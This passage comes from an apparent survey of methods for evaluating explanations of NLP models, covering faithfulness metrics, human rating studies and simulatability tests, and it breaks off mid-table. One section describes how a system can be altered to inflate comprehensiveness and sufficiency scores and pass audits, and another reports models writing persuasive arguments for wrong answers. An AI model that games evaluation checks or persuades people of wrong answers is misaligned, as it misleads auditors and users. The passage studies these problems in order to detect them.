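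Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high diagnosticity and need few model runs, but both metrics scored the real explanation higher than the random one in only about three pairs out of four. Some of these failures may be due to the explanations rather than the metrics, since a poor real explanation can be worse than a lucky random one. Chan and colleagues prove that if this happens in a share ε of the pairs, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. If 10% of the real explanations were worse than the random ones they were paired with, the true diagnosticity of comprehensiveness on BERT would be between about 67% and 87%.

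The comparison also favours metrics that delete words, since LIME and word omission work in much the same way. It is an easy test as well, because a metric that can distinguish LIME from random numbers may still be unable to distinguish LIME from SHAP. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) accepts that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are generally more effective than the alternatives, but warns of their out-of-distribution problem.

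Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, ran a similar check, applying 14 metrics to nine real explanation methods and three dummy ones, such as random highlights. The metrics were not fully reliable at ranking the dummies. Some metrics also gave such similar results that using them together may add little.

### Models whose reasons are known

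A harder test uses a model built to have a known reason for its outputs. For example, the tester can plant a shortcut by adding a meaningless word, such as "zq", to most of the positive reviews in the training data and training a classifier on that data. If inserting "zq" into negative reviews then changes the classifier's predictions to positive, it has learned the shortcut. For those reviews, a sound metric should score a highlight on "zq" better than a highlight on any other word, and the tester reports how often it does. Hooker and colleagues relied on the same idea in their data, where four of the 16 features were informative.

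A single planted word is an easy case for comprehensiveness, because the tester confirmed the shortcut in much the same way as the metric measures it. In a harder version, the tester plants two interchangeable words and puts both into the test reviews. As with "dull" and "boring", a highlight on only one of them then gets a comprehensiveness near zero, although the classifier does use that word. The low score is correct if the highlight is meant to show that the output depended on that word, but wrong if it is meant to show that the word was enough to produce the output.

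Another way to check a metric is to test it on a model simple enough to read. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about single features. Anyone can follow an input's path through the tree and list the features along it. They used two sets of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and one with textured backgrounds. On the black backgrounds, blacking out part of an image produces a fairly normal picture, which reduces the out-of-distribution problem. They then scored the trees' own explanations with four metrics, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation. Every metric should have given a perfect score, but even the best was 30% off. They concluded that current metrics are not reliable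 enough for real use.

That conclusion goes too far, because their "perfect" explanation is perfect only in some respects. It correctly lists the pixels on the path, but it weights each pixel by how well the tree's question about it sorted the training images. That weight may differ from how much the output for one image changes when the pixel changes. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the two match, so they may have scored the explanation poorly for something it wasn't meant to show. The experiment also used images, so it cannot show how large the error would be on text.

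### Editing what a model believes

When a metric is tested on pairs of written explanations, the worse explanation in each pair can't be random text, because any metric might give that a low score for the wrong reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solve this by editing a fact stored in a model, so that one copy has Berlin as the capital of France and another has London. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" matches the first copy but not the second. A metric passes if it gives a higher score to the explanation that matches the fact stored in the copy being explained.

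They applied this to four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects of a given type, and answering questions that require several facts. They ran each task on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which gave eight measurements for each metric. They tested seven metrics, most of them described in the previous section, including the four ways of damaging a chain of thought.

| Metric | Lowest result | Highest result |
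|---|---|---|
| Reword the chain | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| Add a mistake to the chain | 40.5% | 59.9% |
| Cut the chain off early | 28.6% | 75.2% |
| Replace the chain with dots | 26.6% | 82.4% |
| CC-SHAP, for chains of thought | 31.8% | 93.9% |
| Simulatability | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Insert a word | 0% | 0% |

Rewording was the most reliable metric, but it beat chance by a statistically significant margin in only five of the eight measurements. No metric did so on the questions that require several facts. Results also varied greatly between models. Replacing the chain with dots picked out the true explanation in 82.4% of the fact-checking cases with Qwen but only 28.0% with Gemma. In a smaller comparison of Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the metrics did not consistently improve with size.

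The very low figures for simulatability and word insertion again come from ties, because both gave only a pass or a fail. Zaman and Srivastava confirmed this by scoring the four damage tests two ways. Replacing the chain with dots succeeded on 0.8% of Qwen's fact-checking cases when they recorded only whether the answer changed, and on 82.4% when they recorded how much the answer's probability changed. Testers who can see the probabilities should therefore use them, and those who can't should report ties separately from errors.

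The test depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether each edited model predicted the text of the true explanation better than that of the false one. The edited models nearly always did so on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogies. The highest figure in the table, 93.9% for CC-SHAP, comes from the analogies, so it is weak evidence that CC-SHAP works.

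In the main experiments, they also edited the models by stating the new facts in the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves. Scores were generally lower when they altered the model's weights instead, or used explanations the model wrote. The metrics may therefore be less accurate for self-explanations in ordinary use than the table suggests.

### Agreement between metrics

When nobody knows which explanation is better, a tester can at least check whether metrics of the same property agree. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) made the largest such comparison in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They tested 7,560 combinations of 17 explanation methods, 20 metrics, and various models and datasets. The metrics covered faithfulness, robustness (whether an explanation is stable under small changes to the input) and complexity (whether it is concise). All the data were images or three-dimensional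 shapes, so the results may not carry over to text.

For each explanation method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks it received from metrics of the same property varied less than random ranks would. The metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP and two other methods related to SHAP. For four others, including DeepLIFT, they agreed significantly more than random ranks would in only about 27% of cases. The choice of model or dataset had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed.

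They recommend ranking the methods separately on each metric, then reporting both a method's average rank and the spread of its ranks. Suppose one method ranks 5th on all five metrics, while another ranks 1st, 1st, 5th, 9th and 9th. Both have an average rank of 5, and only the spread shows that the second method's rank depends heavily on the metric.

Metrics can agree and still be wrong. The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, yet they gave some compact, tidy heatmaps higher complexity scores than scattered dots. Klein and colleagues attribute this to all three metrics treating each pixel separately, without accounting for whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other.

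### Raising a score without improving the explanation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They added a second model that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or has had them removed. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its labels and highlights stay the same. For the other texts, the system reports a probability for the original label of 1 if only the highlighted words remain and 0 if they have been removed.

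Suppose the classifier labels a review positive with a probability of 0.7, and the probability falls to 0.4 without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. The altered system outputs 0 when those words are removed, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for this review. Users would not notice any difference on ordinary reviews. On a set of film reviews, the trick raised the average comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89. It raised the average for random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick.

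The trick works because texts with missing words are easy to recognise. Training the evaluated model on masked texts makes such texts less unusual but does not prevent every kind of gaming. Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a set of metrics that uses a separate model trained on randomly masked texts to judge whether the highlighted words support the label. EVAL-X is supposed to catch highlights that merely encode the answer, for instance by marking a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one, but simple encodings of this kind achieved the best possible scores.

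Few developers would build such a system on purpose, but someone who tries hundreds of model versions and keeps the one with the best comprehensiveness score may select for a milder form of the same behavior. The risk is greater when the company that supplies the explanations also wants to pass an audit. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) treats passing an audit as necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation can match the classifier closely and still mislead, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's did.

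Anyone who optimises a model or method for one metric should therefore judge the result with a metric they did not use during development. An auditor can also check the raw probabilities, since extreme values on texts with words removed are a reason to investigate. In the altered system, the average probability on texts without their highlighted words fell from 77.7% to 1.6%, and on highlighted words alone it rose to 100%.

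### Measurement error or an incomplete definition

Shanklin and colleagues argue that their eight metrics disagree because each defines a different quantity, not because they all measure the same one badly. Even perfect measurement would therefore not make them equal. The example with four features supports this, since three metrics give three different winners even though every score is exact and there is no random variation.

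They also reject the idea that researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. They argue that all eight metrics apply the same standard, which is whether a claim about the model holds when someone runs the model on altered inputs. This argument is weaker, because their formula allows only metrics of that kind. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject all eight, and the paper doesn't show that this view is wrong.

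Measurement error is still a serious problem. Comprehensiveness depends on what replaces a deleted word. A test of chains of thought does well with one model and worse than chance with another on the same task. A score can rise from 0.18 to 0.89 while every label and highlight stays the same. An incomplete definition doesn't explain any of these results.

When metrics disagree, a tester can often find out why by repeating each one with different arbitrary settings, such as another random seed or another substitute for deleted words. If comprehensiveness ranks LIME first with one substitute and last with another, the metric is sensitive to that setting, and averaging over settings or training the model on masked texts may help. If comprehensiveness always ranks LIME first and sufficiency always ranks it last, the two metrics probably measure different properties, and the tester has to choose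 between them.

This check can't settle every case because, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge, some settings may belong to either category. For example, the values that replace the applicant's own in the credit notices are part of the claim, while the choice between deleting and masking a word in a film review is usually a technical detail.

Researchers should decide what claim they want to test before choosing a metric, because they can't measure a metric's error without knowing what it is supposed to measure. Even a reliable metric doesn't help the reader if it tests the wrong claim.

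### Choosing and reporting

Mohammadi and colleagues propose a protocol with two tiers. In the first, every study reports fidelity, faithfulness (tested by altering the input or intervening on the model) and completeness (whether the explanation accounts for everything that mattered). The second depends on the field, and might be expert clinical review in medicine, a regulatory audit in finance, a fairness audit in hiring, or a user study for a chatbot. A study would start by identifying the task and the people the explanation serves, and end by publishing its data, its procedures for altering inputs and any user study materials.

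The protocol makes it harder to report a favourable metric and leave out the rest, and its second tier keeps the intended users in view. But it has not been tested, and following it to the letter leaves several problems:

- It does not determine which faithfulness test to use, although that choice can decide the result.
- Many explanations produce no outputs of their own, so a study cannot report their fidelity.
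- Mohammadi and colleagues define completeness through SHAP, whose exact scores always add up to the output that they explain. SHAP passes by design, even if its way of removing words is misleading.
- Some of the measures they list for particular fields, such as recall for literature reviews, describe how accurate the model is and reveal nothing about its explanations.
- Expert review mostly tests plausibility.

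The protocol also treats the technical tests as common to all fields, with only the second tier changing. The credit notices show that the setting affects the technical tests too, since it determines which applicant to use as a reference. A tester can keep the two tiers but settle the claim before either of them:

1. Write down, in one sentence, what the explanation claims about the model and who will rely on it.
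2. Decide which alterations to make, what response would support the claim and how to combine the results. Give a reason for each choice, and note any choice for which the setting provides none.
3. Pick a metric that matches these decisions before seeing any scores.
4. Test the metric on the same model and kind of text, at least against random explanations and preferably with a planted shortcut or a known edit. Count ties separately. If the metric does no better than chance, do not use it.
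5. Run the metric with several arbitrary settings. Report the spread, the score of a random baseline and the result of at least one other metric. Do not average metrics that test different claims.
6. Carry out the check that the field requires, with the people who will use the explanation.
7. Publish the altered inputs, code and study materials.

Suppose an editor will read only the highlighted words of long reviews. The claim is that those words are enough to support the label, so the main metric is sufficiency, and the cut-off is the share of words the editor will see. An invented report might give sufficiency as 0.08 for the chosen method and 0.33 for random words. When the metric was tested, real highlights scored better than random ones in 81% of pairs and tied in 2%. Masking words instead of deleting them changed the scores but not the order of the methods. A different method came first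 on comprehensiveness. The report includes that result too, and explains that the editor does not need to know whether other words would also have been enough.

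## Asking people to rate explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Raters can see the input, the output and the explanation, but not what the model did, so they can judge only whether the explanation looks right, which is plausibility. If they understood the model well enough to check the explanation, they would not need one. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose a convincing explanation correctly describes how a system reached its answer. A developer then swaps in another system that gives the same answer for a different reason, but keeps the explanation. The explanation is no longer faithful, but readers cannot see any difference and will rate it as before.

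Jacovi and Goldberg also object to comparing explanations with reasons that people wrote or marked in advance. Those reasons reflect what a person thinks the model should do, so an accurate explanation of a model's mistake gets a low score. The earlier highlight on "drama" would score badly even though it exposed the classifier's fault. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether someone will reoffend and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

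People can still help with faithfulness tests. In the hint test, for example, someone has to read the chain of thought and decide whether it gives the professor's opinion as a reason. They are judging the text, and the evidence about the model comes from the changed answer. Raters go beyond what they can know only when asked to judge whether a stated reason was the real one.

Luo and colleagues point out that an explanation is useless unless its reader can understand it to some degree, and that people who distrust a model's explanations are unlikely to act on its output. A low clarity rating from the intended readers is therefore good evidence of a problem. A high rating is weaker evidence that the explanation works, because Hase and Bansal's results suggest that people can feel they understand a model and still be wrong about it.

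### Rating scales and rankings

The simplest method is to show people a statement and have them rate it on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For an editor checking film review labels, the statements might be "The explanation is easy to understand" for clarity, "The explanation tells me what I need to know" for satisfaction, and "I would publish this label without checking it" for trust. Each quality needs its own statement because an explanation can be clear and still leave out what the editor wants to know. Trust ratings also need separate averages for right and wrong labels, because high trust in a wrong label is a failure.

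Schuff and colleagues ran a study of this kind on HotpotQA, a set of questions that a system answers from parts of ten Wikipedia articles. The system also selects the sentences that support its answer, which serve as its explanation. The study compared ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random sentences. Each of 75 crowd workers saw one system's output for 25 questions from a pool of 100, in random order and with two attention checks. For each question, they rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide if it was, and whether it helped them understand how the model "came up with its answer". The last rating measures only a feeling of understanding, since the workers had no way to find out what the model had done. After the 25 questions, they rated the system's usability and their own mental effort.

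If each rater sees only one system, raters cannot guess which one the researchers favour. However, a difference in ratings may then come from the raters rather than the systems. Showing every system to every rater solves that problem, but it makes sessions longer and the comparison more obvious, so raters may guess which system is favoured.

Raters can also choose the best of several explanations or rank them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used this method to decide which of four language models wrote the most believable arguments. Four people compared the arguments for 40 question-and-answer pairs and found it hard to choose because the arguments were so similar. A ranking shows which explanation people prefer, but not whether any is good enough, so raters should be able to answer "no difference" and "none is acceptable".

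With either instrument, the tester should hide which method produced each explanation and include a deliberately poor one, such as a fluent reason copied from a different review. If raters score the poor explanation about as highly as the real ones, their ratings cannot distinguish between methods of similar quality.

### Scoring explanations against human ones

Many researchers collect human explanations once and then score every new method against them automatically. For highlights, people mark the words that justify the correct label, and the tester measures the overlap. In the sentence "The plot is dull and the acting is not good enough to save it", suppose people mark "dull", "not", "good" and "enough", and a method highlights "dull", "not" and "acting". Two of the method's three words match, so its precision is 2/3. It found two of the four marked words, so its recall is 1/2. The usual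 summary is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

How people mark words affects which words they choose. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's selections changed greatly depending on whether the interface let them mark several words at once.

For written explanations, the tester compares the model's text with a reference, which is an explanation that a person wrote. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the text's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, with a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. ROUGE is similar but usually measures how much of the reference the text covers. BERTScore compares words using a language model's numerical representations of them, so a synonym can count as a partial match.

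Suppose the reference is "The reviewer found the film boring". The explanation "The reviewer found the film exciting" shares five of its six words with the reference, along with four of five word pairs, three of four triples and two of three four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these fractions, or 0.76. The explanation "The plot is dull" shares one word and no pairs, so its BLEU score is 0, even though it gives much the same reason as the reference. BERTScore should handle "dull" better, but "exciting" may still score well because it appears in the same kinds of sentences as "boring".

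### How well the scores track ratings

In 2021 Clinciu and colleagues compared 11 automatic scores with people's ratings of explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other. According to Schuff and colleagues, the best score had an average rank correlation of 0.39 with the ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ratings for clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Also in 2021, Kayser and colleagues tested ten scores on explanations of answers about images, and the best reached 0.29.

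The HotpotQA study extended this comparison to systems that researchers had built to compete on a public leaderboard. Most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5, though a few were moderate. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Schuff and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which usually gives lower values on the same data. Noisy ratings may explain some of the weakness, since each system had only five raters and even a perfect automatic score could not correlate strongly with noisy averages. But the same raters' judgments of whether answers were correct did match the automatic scores for answers, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the weakness.

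### Why human reasons are a weak standard

The correlations are weak partly because human explanations are a poor standard. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that researchers treat the words people marked as the gold standard for highlights, even though those words may score poorly on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Both scores depend on the model, so a low score doesn't mean that people marked the wrong words. The classifier may have used other words, or it may handle a few words out of context badly. If it used other words, a method that matched the human marks perfectly would be unfaithful.

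Human-written reasons do not always help a model either. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, added such reasons to multiple-choice questions and measured the accuracy of T5, a small language model. One set of reasons, CoS-E, had a reputation for being noisy. When T5 trained and answered with these reasons in its input, its accuracy was 87.8%, against 69.5% without them. But when a copy that had trained without them saw them only in the test, it did worse than with no reasons at all. Reasons from another dataset, ECQA, helped in both situations. Yao and colleagues therefore score a set of reasons by adding the two effects:

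score = gain when the model trains and answers with the reasons + gain when it only answers with them

This is a useful check on a dataset, but it would be a poor new standard of quality. With ECQA's reasons, which discuss every answer option, accuracy after training rose from 57.2% to 98.9%. Such high accuracy suggests the reasons often give the answer away, which would help a model whether or not people found them clear.

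People also give different reasons from each other. Yao and colleagues mention researchers who wrote new explanations for CoS-E questions and found that the new ones had a very low BLEU score against the originals. For subjective tasks such as identifying hate speech, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that an evaluation should accept several valid explanations, because the differences may reflect people's values and backgrounds. One way to do this is to collect reasons from several people for each text and score each person against the others. If people reach an average F1 of 0.55 against each other, a method that scores 0.57 agrees with them as well as they agree with each other, and a higher score would mean little.

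### Three faults in common practice

Schuff and colleagues trace the trouble to three habits, and their study has evidence on each.

Researchers use automatic scores without checking that they reflect any benefit to users. On HotpotQA, the human-marked answers and sentences have a perfect score by definition. But when Schuff and colleagues presented these as a system's output, participants gave higher usability ratings to seven of the ten real systems and to an artificial system that gave the correct answer with every sentence from the articles. Some of these differences were small, but they suggest that participants wanted more context than the people who built the dataset had assumed.

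Researchers also merge several qualities into one number. The leaderboard ranks systems by a joint F1, which multiplies the precision for the answer by the precision for the sentences, does the same for recall, and combines the two products. A system with perfect answers but 0.5 precision and recall for its sentences gets a joint F1 of 0.5, the same as a system with those results reversed, although their users would have very different complaints. In a statistical analysis of which scores and ratings vary together, the automatic scores for answers formed a clear group with people's ratings of correctness, but no score for explanations matched any particular rating.

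The third habit is ranking systems by a single score. One system, S2G-large, was fourth among the real systems on joint F1 and third on usability, but last on a score for whether the answer appears in the selected sentences. Schuff and colleagues also found that, among systems submitted within 12 months of each other, the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings fell over time from moderately positive to weak or negative. This fits Goodhart's law, but the evidence is tentative because there were only ten real systems, so each period contains very few.

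Their alternative is a leaderboard that ranks systems in groups without combining their scores. A system belongs in the top group if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose system A has ratings of 4.5 for clarity and 3.0 for usefulness, B has 3.5 and 4.0, and C has 3.4 and 3.8. A and B share first place because A is rated higher for clarity and B for usefulness, while C ranks below them because B has higher ratings on both. The procedure then removes the top group and repeats with the remaining systems.

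This avoids arbitrary weights, but it separates systems poorly when there are many scores. With six human measures and 15 systems, eight tied for first, including one that paired random answers with the human-marked sentences. Schuff and colleagues warn that adding scores without adding systems can put every system in one group. A developer who knows the purpose of an explanation would do better to set a minimum for each quality that matters and then compare the systems that meet it.

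### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Ratings are most misleading when the model is wrong. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to argue for the second-best answers to 500 commonsense questions. Three crowd workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was, before and after reading the argument, by choosing 1, 3 or 5. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with arguments from GPT-4, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5. The ratings given before reading should not depend on which model wrote the argument, but they differ by up to 0.78, which is more than the largest increase after reading. The comparison between models is therefore unreliable, though the increase for all three suggests that the arguments did persuade people.

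Palta and colleagues ran a more careful test. They took 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, and chose the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. Five people rated each answer's plausibility from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") in each of three conditions: with no argument, with the argument for it, and with the argument against it. The ratings without an argument come from an earlier study.

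| | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, correct answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social questions, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General questions, correct answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General questions, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible and correct ones less so. The gap between correct and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on the social questions, and from 1.9 to just over 1.0 on the general ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. Or the new raters may have avoided the ends of the scale, though this does not explain why opposing arguments pushed the low ratings for wrong answers even lower. The effect of supporting arguments on the social questions was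 not quite statistically significant when the analysis pooled correct and wrong answers, which moved in opposite directions. Participants could answer these everyday questions themselves, so their ratings reflected what they already knew as well as the arguments.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used exam questions from many subjects. Each of 205 participants saw 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, with explanations by Llama-3.3-70B. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating. When the main reason was the explanation, as in roughly 65% of cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones. When participants relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

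The nearly equal trust ratings of 4.53 and 4.59 don't represent the whole study, because they cover only cases where people credited the explanation. People who notice an error will often credit their own knowledge instead, so these cases leave out many of the errors they caught. Over all cases, trust was about 0.4 points lower for wrong answers. Fan and colleagues had also filtered out the least trustworthy explanations beforehand, so the study shows how convincing selected explanations can be, not how convincing explanations usually are.

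The difference in trust between correct and wrong answers depended heavily on the question's subject and difficulty. On easy questions, trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for correct ones, whereas on hard questions participants trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). Participants tended to trust explanations with citations or statistics most, and they trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or sympathy.

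In all three studies the researchers told a model which answer to defend, so the explanations were not accounts of how the models had reached their own answers. The results still matter for any rating study, because a method that writes persuasive explanations for wrong answers will score highly if raters see only correct outputs, or if the report averages correct and wrong ones together. A tester should include enough wrong outputs to analyse separately, and ask raters how plausible the answer is with and without the explanation. Ratings do not show whether people then make worse decisions, so that has to be tested separately.

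### What a rating study must report

A report should state how the researchers recruited and paid the raters, whether the raters knew the subject and the language well, and whether they resembled the intended readers. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 158 user studies of explanations for recommender systems, which suggest things such as films or products. They found that participants did not necessarily represent the people who use such systems, and that reporting was inconsistent, with only 114 studies giving even the participants' ages. Schuff and colleagues argue that explanation quality can be measured objectively within a suitable group of readers, but that the result may not hold for another group. Students' ratings, for example, would be of little use for judging what a newspaper editor needs.

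A report should give the number of raters, ratings, explanations and excluded people. In the HotpotQA study, 75 workers each rated 25 questions, producing 1,875 ratings of each statement, but each system's average depends on five people. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so an analysis that treats them all as independent overstates the certainty of its results. Fan and colleagues treated ratings as independent in their main comparisons.

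Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance. Suppose two people judge 100 explanations as clear or unclear and agree on 80. If each calls 80% of them clear, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is then

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

This is much less impressive than 80%. For scales with more than two points, a weighted version counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. Low agreement makes the score of any single explanation unreliable, but an average over many raters and explanations can still show a difference between two systems. Low agreement may also have a real cause, such as experts and beginners wanting different things, so researchers should report the ratings by group before dismissing the differences as noise.

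Finally, the report should print the exact questions, the label on each point of the scale and the screen raters saw. Wardatzky and colleagues had to consult the questions to find out what many studies had measured, because authors used different names for the same effect. Studies that claimed to test whether users could correct a system had asked whether users felt in control of it. Raters can also read a question in unexpected ways. One HotpotQA participant said they treated every answer as incorrect until the system proved it correct. Space for comments helps to catch such readings, and careful wording helps to prevent them. "Is this a good explanation?" could mean that it is clear, that the label is right or that the model really worked that way. Raters can answer a more specific question from what is on the page, such as "Do the highlighted words give you a reason to call this review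 negative?"

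## Testing whether people can predict the model from its explanation

As the results of Hase and Bansal suggest, a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation helps people foresee a model's outputs. A prediction test measures that directly:

1. People see some inputs with the model's outputs, to get an idea of how it behaves.
2. They see other inputs and predict the model's output for each.
3. They receive explanations and make predictions again.
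4. The tester calculates the simulatability gain from the two accuracies.

People have to predict the model's answer, even when it is wrong. If a film review classifier labels every review of a drama positive, the correct prediction for a scathing review of a drama is "positive". *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) called the model a "robot" and told participants to guess its answer even if they thought it unreasonable. Participants also had to choose yes or no every time. If they could not predict the answer, they were told to give the lowest confidence rating and write that they were guessing. If people can skip questions, a method that explains only a few easy cases looks better than it is.

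### Design choices that affect the score

An explanation can reveal the output it explains. LIME's display can include the predicted probability, and a chain of thought usually ends with the answer. If people see the explanation while predicting the output for the same input, they may just read off the answer. One solution is to have people study explained examples, then predict outputs for new inputs without explanations. The other is counterfactual simulation, in which people keep the explanation but predict the output for a changed version of the input.

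Withholding explanations tests whether people have learned something general about the model and can remember it, which suits a developer who will work with the model for months. Changing the input tests whether one explanation shows how the model would treat a similar case, which suits someone contesting a decision. Recent work on language models, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), often uses changed inputs, but an explanation rarely covers everything relevant to the changed question. Annotators in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) followed the explanation wherever it was relevant and used their own knowledge only for what it left out.

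If people must learn from examples, memory affects the result. Hase and Bansal's participants could not look back at their 16 examples while predicting, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore gave people one test example after every two training examples.

The tester also has to choose inputs on which the model is often wrong. If a classifier is right on 80% of reviews, someone who can judge reviews but knows nothing about the classifier can predict 80% of its outputs by giving the true label. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 samples per dataset on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate, so a participant could score that well while ignoring the explanations. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs,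 so a participant who always gave the true label would score 50%.

Balancing makes the test less realistic, because the model people use will not be wrong half the time. Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 points where the model is right and by 10 where it is wrong. The average gain is 6 points in a balanced test, but only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points for a model that is right 80% of the time. Reporting the two gains separately lets readers calculate the average for their own model.

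If everyone predicts first without explanations and then with them, practice may account for some of the gain. A control group that does both rounds without explanations can measure this. If accuracy rises from 61% to 66% with explanations and from 61% to 64% in the control group, the explanations contributed about 2 of the 5 points. Another option is to give each person explanations for a random half of the questions, though what they learn from those may carry over to the rest.

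### Few clear gains in the first careful test

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. After exclusions and some repeat visits, they had 39 tests with 2,166 predictions. Each test covered one explanation method on either film reviews or income records.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Half of the edits changed the model's output.

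Besides LIME, the methods were Anchor, which finds a short rule that nearly guarantees the output; a prototype method, which shows the most similar known example; a decision boundary method, which lists small edits that would change the output; and a composite of all four. The table combines the two tests and gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with its 95% margin of error. Before people saw the explanations, their average accuracy was 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on income records.

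| Method | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on income records produced a clear gain. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same predictions by type of test, the prototype method also produced a clear gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. That makes two clear results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. By the second round of the forward test, participants had studied the 16 examples twice, so even a clear gain there might come partly from the repeated study rather than the explanations.

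This study's margins of error are too wide to show that explanations do not help people predict text classifiers, although later papers often cite it as evidence of this. LIME's true effect on film reviews could be anywhere from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 10.

In one of the failures, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that label. The edited review began "A teary film", and the classifier labelled it negative. Participants couldn't have predicted this from Anchor's rule, which only covers reviews that contain "bittersweet". A useful explanation would have needed to show what happens without the word.

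### When people already expect the answer

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People call this argument invalid more often than a logically identical one about cats. In a prediction test, people may likewise ignore the explanation and predict the answer they believe is correct, and if the model is good, their predictions will often be right.

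González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested this with 123 crowd workers, who each made 35 predictions. Two models answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. One got about 75% of the questions right. The other took the last word of the question and selected its first occurrence in the passage. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would select "recorded" instead of "9th century".

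Participants marked the words they thought the model had selected and then saw its actual answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the ten words that scored highest under either plain or integrated gradients. González and colleagues also ran each model on passages with an added sentence that misleads models but not people. The table gives the share of the model's answers that people predicted, excluding each person's first 15 predictions, which counted as training.

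| Model and passages | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
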